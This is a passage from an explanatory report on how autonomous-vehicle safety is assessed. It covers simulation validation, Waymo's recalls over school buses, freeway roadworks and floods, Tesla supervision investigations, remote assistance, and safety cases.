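A track isn't the road either, so a better check is to compare old simulations with what happened later in traffic. The Chandler study makes a rough comparison possible. The middle column below counts the simulations in which Waymo's software avoided the crash, and the last column comes from its safety record to June 2026:

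| Type of crash | Avoided in simulation | Injury crashes on the road, compared with human drivers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | −86% |
| Rear-end | 2 of 5 | −48% |

The simulations correctly predicted that Waymo would be weakest in rear-end crashes and have a large advantage in almost every other type. The numbers match so closely partly by luck, because the simulations covered only fatal crashes in one suburb, using software from 2021, and some rows contain only a few cases. The road figures also include any crashes caused by Waymo's own mistakes, which the simulations left out. The simulations included only the first two parties to a crash, so they couldn't have predicted Waymo's 23 secondary crashes.

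Simulations can also get human behaviour wrong. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares real crashes with those that several programs generate for testing. Real drivers brake harder and harder as a collision approaches, but in two of the programs, LD-Scene and Strive, the other vehicle mostly keeps accelerating into the car under test. A car might fail such a test and still do well on the road, where the other driver would brake too. Engineers might also train the car to escape from drivers who behave in ways that real drivers rarely do. The paper's own program, CrashSim, reproduces the braking more faithfully, which makes its crashes more realistic but doesn't yet show that a car's score in them predicts its crash rate.

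Researchers have begun to use world models, which are neural networks that learn from recordings how a scene develops and can then generate new scenes. Liu and colleagues consider models such as NVIDIA's Cosmos promising, but say that imitating human drivers accurately over long periods remains difficult. World models are also subject to the curse of rarity, because a model trained mostly on ordinary traffic has few emergencies in its training data, and the emergencies it generates may therefore be its least realistic scenes.

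### When a pass is evidence about the road

Passing a test is informative only if a dangerous car would probably have failed it, so the test must first cover the dangers the car will meet. Waymo checked its library of test scenarios against 419 simulated collisions from road testing, each of which followed a safety driver's takeover. The library had no scenario similar to 106 of them (25%). Nearly half of the missing ones involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added all 106, but the share missing from the next batch of collisions would measure coverage better than the size of the library.

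The library is also deliberately limited to conflicts that someone else starts, with the car's equipment working. Waymo uses other tests for the situations the library leaves out. A perfect score would therefore be no evidence that a car can handle the kind of roadworks that led to California's freeway ban.

The test must also match real driving closely enough for the result to hold on the road, and it must match more closely when the safety margin is small. A slightly wrong braking model makes no difference if a simulated car stops 10 metres short of a pedestrian, but if it stops only 20 centimetres short, the same error could mean that a real car would hit the pedestrian. A developer who publishes only the number of passes hides these distances, and could easily publish them as well.

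To turn test results into a crash rate, testers must weight each scenario by how often it occurs on real roads. Nobody knows those frequencies exactly, so the crash rate should be given as a range. If the cut-in could be five times more or less frequent than estimated, an estimate of 2 crashes per 10 million miles becomes a range of 0.4 to 10. Testers can use a library without weights, such as Waymo's, to compare how well two versions handle a set of conflicts, but not to calculate a crash rate.

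Finally, the developers must not have tuned the car to the test. Suppose a car fails 130 of 13,000 scenarios and engineers fix those failures one by one. The car now passes them all, but it might still fail 100 of 13,000 new scenarios of the same kinds. Testers can guard against this by keeping some scenarios from the engineers or by generating new ones for every test, as the Michigan researchers did by randomising the traffic on each lap. Scanlon and colleagues warn that judging Waymo's software by the Chandler crashes alone would risk fitting it to those crashes. Waymo considers every crash it learns about for its test library, which is sensible engineering, but once a crash has been used to train or correct the software, avoiding that crash is poor evidence that the software will avoid the next one.

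## Why do cars with few injury crashes still enter road works and pass school buses?

In November 2025, Waymo finished installing a software update meant to stop its cars driving past stopped school buses. It had validated the update before release, but the cars kept passing school buses, and a year later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix had worked. Waymo's cars also kept entering freeway roadworks after the company had changed their software and restricted where they could drive. These incidents caused very few collisions, so they barely affect Waymo's injury rate, which is 82% below its human benchmark.

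### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that was letting children off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and a second arm extended from its front bumper to keep children where the driver could see them. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and down the other side. NHTSA described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), when it opened an investigation that October. The investigators thought similar incidents had very likely already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week.

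Schools soon reported more cases. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations and Austin's school district recorded 19, according to The Straits Times. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to two parts of its software that were each reasonable on their own. One keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses, and had been in use for some time without causing this behaviour. The other predicts what other road users intend to do, and was changed in a release that most of the fleet received in mid-September. After that change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path.

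These cars had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly, but they then wrongly prioritized keeping out of the bus's way over staying stopped for children.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a software recall for 3,067 vehicles, which is a formal report of a safety defect with a software update as the remedy. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

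Texas officials asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company also said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports. In its filing, Waymo added that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid people. That is true but only partly reassuring, because a computer's fast reactions don't shorten the braking distance. The law makes drivers stop because a child can step out from behind a bus too late for any driver to brake.

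On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the defect. The regulator said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every car had the update (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

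Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. NHTSA's public filing doesn't give the total number of incidents, as the blog Bot Mutiny points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The periods before and after the fix also differ greatly in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles at 2 million a week. Suppose there were 40 violations in that time and 60 in the next 35 weeks of school, when the fleet drove 4 million miles a week. Most would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen about 80%, from 2.2 per million miles to 0.43.

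Waymo's reply has a different weakness, which is that a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and the police act on it. Waymo found the earliest known case of the fault in its own data, and nobody had issued a citation for it. Schools were also closed for much of the summer, so there were fewer school buses to pass. Waymo could give a better answer by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars encountered each month and how many they passed illegally.

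At least one of the later violations also had a different cause. In Austin on 12 January 2026, the remote worker gave a wrong answer about a bus's signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for that bus, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. Human drivers break this law too, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before it decided on the recall. The filing doesn't include those rates, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's cars were better or worse.

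### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars began driving into roadworks. The table draws on two of Waymo's recall filings. One is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes the other.

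| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | 7 | drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | entered lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles | tightened the limits on where cars could drive |
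| 9 November | 3 | entered roadworks marked with cones | added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November |

In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise temporary signs. These are harder to handle than permanent ones because the stored map may still show an open road, and each road crew places its signs and cones a little differently.

Waymo says that in the incidents of 18 May, its software may have either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second possibility resembles the school-bus fault. If the software gives a slow vehicle ahead more weight than a row of cones, the path it scores as safest may lead into the closed lane, which looks empty until the car reaches the workers.

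Elliot Slade was riding with his fiancée in May when their Waymo drove through a construction zone and police chased it. He told CBS News that there were signs and lights, and that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). It eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

After the June update, Waymo's cars were supposed to recognise roadworks better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow down when they might be in a work zone. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and began returning them to freeways on 25 June, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July. Waymo expanded freeway service to Austin in September.

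Then, on 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Six days later, the DMV banned Waymo from California freeways, noting that the new incidents had happened despite the corrections Waymo made after May. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall because its driverless cars had driven into closed freeway lanes. It had already taken the cars off freeways as a temporary measure. When it announced the recall the next day, it was still working on a permanent remedy. A spokesperson called this recall and another filed the same day "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

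### Police officers directing traffic

The other recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, an officer signalled a Waymo to stop at a junction, and it did. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. Once the junction looked clear, the car drove forward without a new signal from the officer and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo found that its software didn't reliably keep following an officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight.

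People know that an officer's signal to stop still applies when a passing lorry hides the officer. The car needed to retain the instruction until someone cancelled it. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

Waymo says this is the only collision it has linked to the fault. It started installing a fix in mid-September, four months after the crash, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, and finished on 6 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each of the two November recalls covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

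On the day Waymo finished that update, one of its cars tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them, usually by weaving slowly across the lanes. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. Officers use the movement of their cars to tell drivers to stay behind. Software that treats the patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles will try to pass them, because that is the right response to most slow vehicles.

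### Flooded streets and a power cut

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mph limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep and slowed the car but didn't stop it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood washed the car off the road, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports. The error was in the car's response to the water it had detected. Designing that response isn't easy, because most standing water is shallow and stopping on a fast road can cause a rear-end crash.

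Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As a first remedy, on the day of the incident, it kept cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This works only if the company can predict which roads will flood. CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were still entering flooded streets. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

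When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, Waymos stalled at them and blocked streets. The company shut down its service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. One emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. These figures may be unreliable because they come from *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics that misdescribes the remote worker's mistake in Austin.

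Drivers can usually get past a single car that stops at a dark traffic light, but dozens of cars stopping at the same time can block the routes that fire engines need. The power cut was a common-cause failure, meaning that one event affected many cars in the fleet at once. The combined effect was unacceptable, though each car's fallback may have been acceptable on its own.

### Thousands of cars with the same program

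The two Waymos that hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix made the same mistake, and cars with identical software can likewise repeat a mistake at a closed freeway lane. Suppose seven human drivers pass each of 1,000 freeway closures, and each driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering the closed lane by mistake. About seven will do so, nearly always at different sites. If seven cars with identical software pass each closure instead, and the software mishandles one layout in 1,000, seven cars will still enter a closed lane, but all at the same site.

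An average rate doesn't show whether one car's mistake makes the next car more likely to repeat it. If a human driver comes through the cones, a road crew can reasonably expect the next driver to stay out, but if a Waymo comes through, the next Waymo is more likely to do the same.

Waymo's real incidents were similarly concentrated. If the three cars near Burlingame are among the eight incidents in the table's third row, 18 of the 24 incursions happened on four days. "Largely isolated" is therefore a poor description. We would expect such clusters if the shared software was responsible, but they don't prove that it was, because a confusing closure might also mislead several human drivers.

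Because the cars share a program, a company can also correct all of them quickly. Waymo took its fleet off freeways the day after the seven incursions of 18 May, whereas no authority could retrain thousands of human drivers overnight. But a bad update spreads just as easily. The release that caused the school-bus fault reached most cars in mid-September 2025, and Waymo dates the first known violation to 22 September.

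### Why fixing one mistake can leave others

Engineers usually fix the cause they have found, but several causes can produce the same dangerous behaviour. Waymo's school-bus update stopped the software from treating a clear path for the bus as more important than staying still. Even if the update worked perfectly, it might not have prevented the violation of 12 January, when the car moved because of a remote worker's answer. NHTSA's query is meant to find out what caused the incidents that happened after the update.

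A fix can also apply too narrowly. The June freeway update improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. The patrol cars on Interstate 280 were holding back moving traffic, so the improvement may not have applied. Waymo hasn't published enough about the incident to confirm this.

Changing one part of the software can also disturb another, as the new prediction method did in 2025. The rule about not blocking buses had worked without known trouble before that release. Testing the rule or the predictions alone could have missed the error, because it came from how they worked together. The number of combinations grows quickly. A program with 100 behaviours has 4,950 pairs that might interfere, and the school-bus fault involved at least three elements: stopping for the bus, predicting its movement and clearing its path.

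Even a successful correction can create new risks. A car that slows whenever it might be in roadworks is safer for the workers there, but if it often slows for stray cones on an open freeway, other drivers may run into the back of it. To check the June update, engineers would have needed to test it on the closures from the 13 spring incidents, on closures with new layouts, and on harmless scenes that resemble closures.

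### What the injury rate leaves out

When a Waymo illegally passes a school bus and no child steps out, the trip adds miles but no injury to the record, so it very slightly lowers the company's injury rate.

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. It would count a crash in which a Waymo injured a child while passing a school bus on a city street, but not a crash in freeway roadworks. The comparison therefore provides some evidence about how much harm the school-bus violations have caused, but almost none about the harm caused by driving into freeway roadworks.

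As Waymo says, none of the 24 freeway incursions caused a collision, but that is too few cases to show that incursions are harmless. If each one had a 12% chance of causing a collision, there would still be almost a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 24 cases. The true chance per incursion may be far lower than 12%.

One interpretation is that these are rare lapses by a driver that is much safer than humans overall. Waymo's cars had 24 known incursions in about 30 weeks, or roughly 40 a year. Suppose 5% of them led to a serious injury, or 2 a year. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's city-street record implies about 2 crashes a year with a serious injury or death, versus about 44 at the human benchmark rate. Two more would double Waymo's number but leave it about 90% below the benchmark. This estimate mixes freeway incidents with a city-street benchmark, and the 5% is an assumption, but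 it shows that a fleet can have an alarming fault and still be safer than human drivers on average.

The other interpretation is that the incursions are warnings of severe crashes that haven't happened yet. At 65 mph, a car has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy as at 25 mph, and road workers often have only cones between them and the traffic. Because the cars share software, several could enter the same site. The risk also falls on particular people, such as road crews, and a lower average crash rate across a city doesn't make repeated incursions acceptable to them.

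Insurers pricing cover for a fleet also have to allow for changes in software and roads. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each software release as a sudden change in risk and allows for a version that performs well in one city and badly in another. Using 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas, Jang calculates that an estimate of a city's crash rate should give the city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, with the rest going to the average across cities. If a city's own record is such a limited guide, a record from city streets is weak evidence of how a newly opened freeway service will perform.

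The evidence on freeways fits the second interpretation better. Waymo's low injury rate comes from other roads, and its cars entered more closed lanes after the changes it made in April, June and early November. The evidence on school buses is more mixed. Waymo has reported no collisions from those violations and has received no citations since March, which may mean that later updates fixed the problem after the first one didn't.

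The freeway risk would be easier to judge if Waymo published how many closed lanes its cars had encountered and how close they came to any workers. Twenty-four incursions would be a failure rate of 1% if the cars had encountered 2,400 closed lanes, but 0.01% if they had encountered 240,000.

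## Can a human supervisor or remote helper catch the car's mistakes?

When a car's software steers towards a closed lane, a person may still be able to stop the car. In a Tesla running supervised Full Self-Driving, that person is the driver, who can see the road clearly but may have stopped watching it. In a driverless taxi, it can only be a remote helper, who may be a thousand miles away and usually sees the road only after the car sends a request.

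### Why supervisors stop watching

The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show, but even people trying to concentrate are poor at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth measured this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). He had servicemen watch a pointer move around a blank dial one step a second and report every double step. There were 12 double steps every half-hour, and the servicemen missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

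A good driver assistance system is even harder to supervise, because it may go hundreds of miles between dangerous mistakes. With each uneventful trip, the driver also learns that looking away does no harm. In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), 20 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras. Ten had a system that both steered and controlled speed. After a month, those ten were more than twice as likely as at the start to take both hands off the wheel or turn to something like a phone. The group was small, but they were driving on real roads and knew the researchers were filming them.

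Carmakers use cameras to check where the driver is looking, but a driver can look at a hazard and still do nothing. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car on a test track. It drove almost perfectly for about half an hour, then headed for a stationary car or a large bag without braking. Twenty-one people hit the obstacle even though they had seen it. Many had expected the car to avoid it.

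Drivers also need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph in non-emergency conditions. The median takeover time was about 4.5 seconds for those watching the road and 6 seconds for those reading, and the slowest took more than 20. A car at 70 mph covers nearly 190 metres in 6 seconds. People respond faster in an emergency, but the simulator prompted these drivers to take over, and a supervising driver often gets no prompt.

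### The Tesla investigations

NHTSA found the same problem in crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system. It reviewed 956 reported crashes from January 2018 to August 2023, according to *Tesla’s Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes*, a reposted news article. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path, and those crashes killed 14 people. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least 5 seconds, and in 19 of those for at least 10. Most of the drivers in the crashes NHTSA analysed had not braked or steered in time.

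NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued. The crash figures show that many drivers failed to act when they had plenty of time. They don't establish that Autopilot made driving more dangerous, since they include no mileage and no comparison with drivers who weren't using it.

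One of two newer investigations into supervised Full Self-Driving covers the nine crashes in glare, dust and other poor visibility. NHTSA says in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that the software didn't warn drivers that poor visibility was impairing its cameras until immediately before the crash, and that it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A warning that late is almost useless to a driver who needs several seconds to take over.

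Tesla began work on an improved detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden other crashes. In March 2026 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall.

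The other investigation is about cars breaking traffic laws. NHTSA opened it on 7 October 2025 with 58 incidents in which cars had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that the count had reached 62 by 3 December and that Tesla had until 23 February 2026 to answer the regulator's questions. Many of the drivers said the car had given no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla says it repeatedly tells drivers they must be ready to intervene at all times. Those reminders may settle who is responsible, but they don't make a driver quick enough to stop a car that suddenly enters a junction on red.

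*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three further deadly crashes in federal filings that November. The public records are redacted, so outsiders can't tell what the software did. A filing also doesn't mean the system caused the crash, since it may have been switched off up to 30 seconds earlier.

### What a supervised crash rate measures

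A crash rate under supervision depends on how often the software makes a dangerous mistake and how often the driver catches it. The three imaginary cars below have the same supervised rate, counting only crashes that begin with a software mistake:

| Dangerous mistakes per million miles | Share the driver catches | Crashes per million miles with a driver | Crashes per million miles without one |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
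| 100 | 99% | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 2 |

The third column alone doesn't show which car would be safe with an empty driver's seat. The table also shows how better software can fail to make supervised driving safer. If mistakes become ten times rarer but drivers relax and miss ten times as large a share of them, the crash rate stays the same.

Tesla's claim of seven times fewer collisions under supervision has this ambiguity, and so does the crash record of its robotaxis with a safety monitor aboard. Counting interventions doesn't resolve it, because drivers also take over when the car is slow or annoying.

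The supervised crash rate may itself be too low. In a 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, points out that Tesla's figures depend on data the cars send, and that Tesla reportedly received none in several fatal crashes. Crashes violent enough to destroy the equipment that sends the data could therefore be the most likely to be missing from the figures.

### What remote helpers do

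In February 2026, Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that remote staff at Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, can advise a truck but can't steer, brake or accelerate it. Most of the other companies describe a similar arrangement. When a Motional car meets an unusual obstruction, it stops and proposes a plan. The remote helper approves the plan or suggests another path, and the car checks that the path is clear before it moves.

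According to Waymo's letter, its helpers do anything from checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty to suggesting a route around an obstacle. They don't watch cars continuously. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request and keeps driving, or stays stopped, while it waits. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

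A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions. The NTSB reports that after the Santa Monica crash, a Waymo worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. This was useful, but it came too late to keep the car from hitting the child.

Tesla gives its helpers more control. Its letter says they can drive a car directly as a last resort, for example to move it out of a dangerous position. They can take over only when the car is stopped or barely moving, and can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

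### Why nobody can brake from afar

A remote helper sees the road after a delay, and the reply takes time to travel back. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median delay of 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. If a child runs out in front of a car going 40 mph, an American helper who is already watching that car might react in 1.5 seconds. With another 0.3 seconds for the signals, the car travels 32 metres before it begins to brake. A car that reacts by itself in half a second would have stopped in that distance.

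Real helpers would be even slower, because they would first have to receive a request and understand the scene. Waymo says remote assistance isn't meant for avoiding collisions.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, emphasises these delays. It reports one-way averages of 100 to 300 milliseconds, and a worst case of 500 at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. The extra 100 milliseconds each way to Waymo's centres in the Philippines would matter a great deal to someone steering remotely, but it hardly matters when a stopped car is waiting several seconds for an answer.

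### One helper, many cars

Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is one for every 43 cars, though some cars will have been parked or charging. Most other companies don't disclose enough to calculate a ratio. The website Human Progress compares Waymo's ratio with an earlier Chinese requirement of roughly one remote operator for every three cars, which regulators have since loosened. It argues that Waymo's cars must be handling the vast majority of situations alone.

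The ratio rules out people secretly driving Waymo's cars from an office, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the cars ask for help. Seventy helpers on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, or 340 miles per working hour. If a request took 30 seconds and helpers were busy half the time, each could answer 60 an hour, enough for the staff to handle one request about every 6 miles. The true frequency may be far lower, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey what it was.

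Staffing for an average hour can fail when many cars call at once. At 30 seconds each, 70 helpers can answer 140 requests a minute, so if 1,000 cars called together, the last would wait about 7 minutes. Something like this happened in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but a surge of requests for confirmation had created a backlog and added to the congestion. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* instead attributes the problem to dependence on a good internet connection, another shared resource that most of the cars needed at the same time.

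Hiring more helpers would shorten the queue, but they would have little to do on ordinary days. Zoox says it monitors how busy its helpers are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary. Taking cars out of service works when requests for help build gradually, but not when a whole district loses power at once. A better remedy is for the car to treat a dark traffic signal as an all-way stop without asking a helper.

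### The school bus in Austin

The clearest known failure of remote assistance happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, when a remote helper gave a wrong answer about a school bus. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The bus had stopped to pick up children in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has a 35-mph limit, two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. An empty Waymo was approaching from the opposite direction.

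The preliminary report by NTSB uses video to reconstruct what happened:

1. The Waymo stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed, in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right.
5. A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
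6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. Until a person intervened, the Waymo had done better than the five human drivers, who all broke the law.

The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause or said why the helper answered no. Markey's office asks whether the helper had an American driving licence and whether the images were out of date. The licence question is a fair concern about Waymo's helpers abroad, who hold local licences, but this helper was in Michigan. A brief delay in the images is also unlikely to explain the answer, because the bus's signals were already on when the car stopped. The helper may have misread the picture, pressed the wrong button, or seen other cars drive past and concluded that the bus wasn't loading.

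The companies assured Markey that their cars reject unsafe advice. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. It could do so because it had detected the cyclist. In Austin, however, the car needed the fact it was asking about in order to judge the helper's answer. The road ahead was presumably clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong with that answer.

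### When a human check helps

For a remote helper to prevent a dangerous mistake, the car has to ask, the answer has to arrive in time, and it has to be right:

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{asks}) \times P(\text{in time} \mid \text{asks}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{asks, in time})$$

If the car asks for help in 20% of the cases where it would otherwise make a mistake, gets an answer in time in 90% of those, and the answer is right 99% of the time, the helper catches about 18% of the mistakes. Helpers who always answered correctly and in time would raise that only to 20%. If the car asked in 60% of cases instead, the original helpers would catch about 53%.

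Better training for helpers therefore achieves little if the car fails to detect a problem. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't request help. Remote help is best suited to cases where the software detects its own uncertainty and the car can wait safely, such as when it has stopped at a blocked street.

To catch the car's mistakes, a person needs information or judgment that doesn't depend on the car. A supervising driver can see a pedestrian whom the cameras miss, but a remote helper sees mostly what the cameras send, so glare that washes out the image affects the helper too. The helper can still understand the scene better than the car does, for example by recognising that a man in ordinary clothes is directing traffic. Helpers also get less bored than supervising drivers, because they begin each task with a specific question.

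A remote helper's check can do harm when the car's own choice was already safe. Suppose cars stop for 10,000 loading school buses and ask helpers each time whether to pass, and helpers wrongly say yes 1 time in 1,000. The cars would then make 10 illegal passes that they would have avoided by waiting for the stop arms to fold. Waymo could require two people to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, but if both see the same poor image, they may make the same mistake. Waiting takes a minute or so and is much safer.

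Waymo says its helpers provide extra context, even in some situations where the car could proceed confidently without them. It logs every interaction, withdraws a helper's certification after a mistake until the helper has retrained, and says the rate of requests per mile has fallen over time. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidance, but an audit of procedures doesn't show how often helpers give a wrong answer. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% by 2026, though these shares don't show how many requests there were.

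Markey's criticism is strongest on this point. Waymo treats its request rate and its records of incidents involving helpers as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate any of the three probabilities. Waymo could publish how many answers its helpers gave to each kind of request, how long those answers took and how many were wrong, without revealing how its software works.

Waymo refused to suspend service during school-bus hours. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what evidence of illegal driving would make a company stop operating, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead. A safety driver might also have become inattentive, but could have looked at the bus directly and braked without waiting for a request from the car.

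## How do developers and regulators decide that a car is safe enough?

Before a company releases new driving software, it has to decide whether the software is safe enough using many kinds of test results, such as how often the car crashes in simulation, what it does when a camera is blocked and how quickly remote helpers answer. Developers can't simply add these results together, so they use them as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

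UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, specifies what a developer's argument that its car is safe has to cover. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate, so two companies can follow it and accept very different risks.

### A small safety case

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo builds its safety case. The main claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo supports this claim by addressing three groups of hazards. Architectural hazards come from how the car is built, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, and operational hazards come from running the service. Each hazard needs an acceptance criterion, a stated limit that the evidence has to meet.

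Imagine a company that wants to run 300 driverless taxis on the surface streets of one city. Part of its safety case might look like this:

| Hazard | Acceptance criterion | Evidence | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural: dirt blocks a sensor | The car stops safely at least 99.9% of the time | 3,000 tests with blocked sensors and no failures | The tests include the kinds of dirt found on the road |
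| Behavioural: the car hits a pedestrian | Fewer than 0.2 injury crashes per million miles | Weighted simulations give 0.05 to 0.15 | Real pedestrians step out no more often than simulated ones |
| Behavioural: the car passes a loading school bus | Fewer than 1 illegal pass per 10,000 buses | 30,000 buses met and no illegal passes | No later software change affects how the car treats buses |
| Operational: many cars need help at once | Every car gets an answer within 30 seconds | A drill in which all 300 cars call together | The phone network still works in a power cut |

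The sensor and school-bus rows use the 3/*r* rule. For example, if cars encounter 30,000 school buses without illegally passing any, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of illegal passes is below 1 in 10,000. The limit for pedestrians is lower than the human rate of about 0.34 implied by Waymo's benchmarks.

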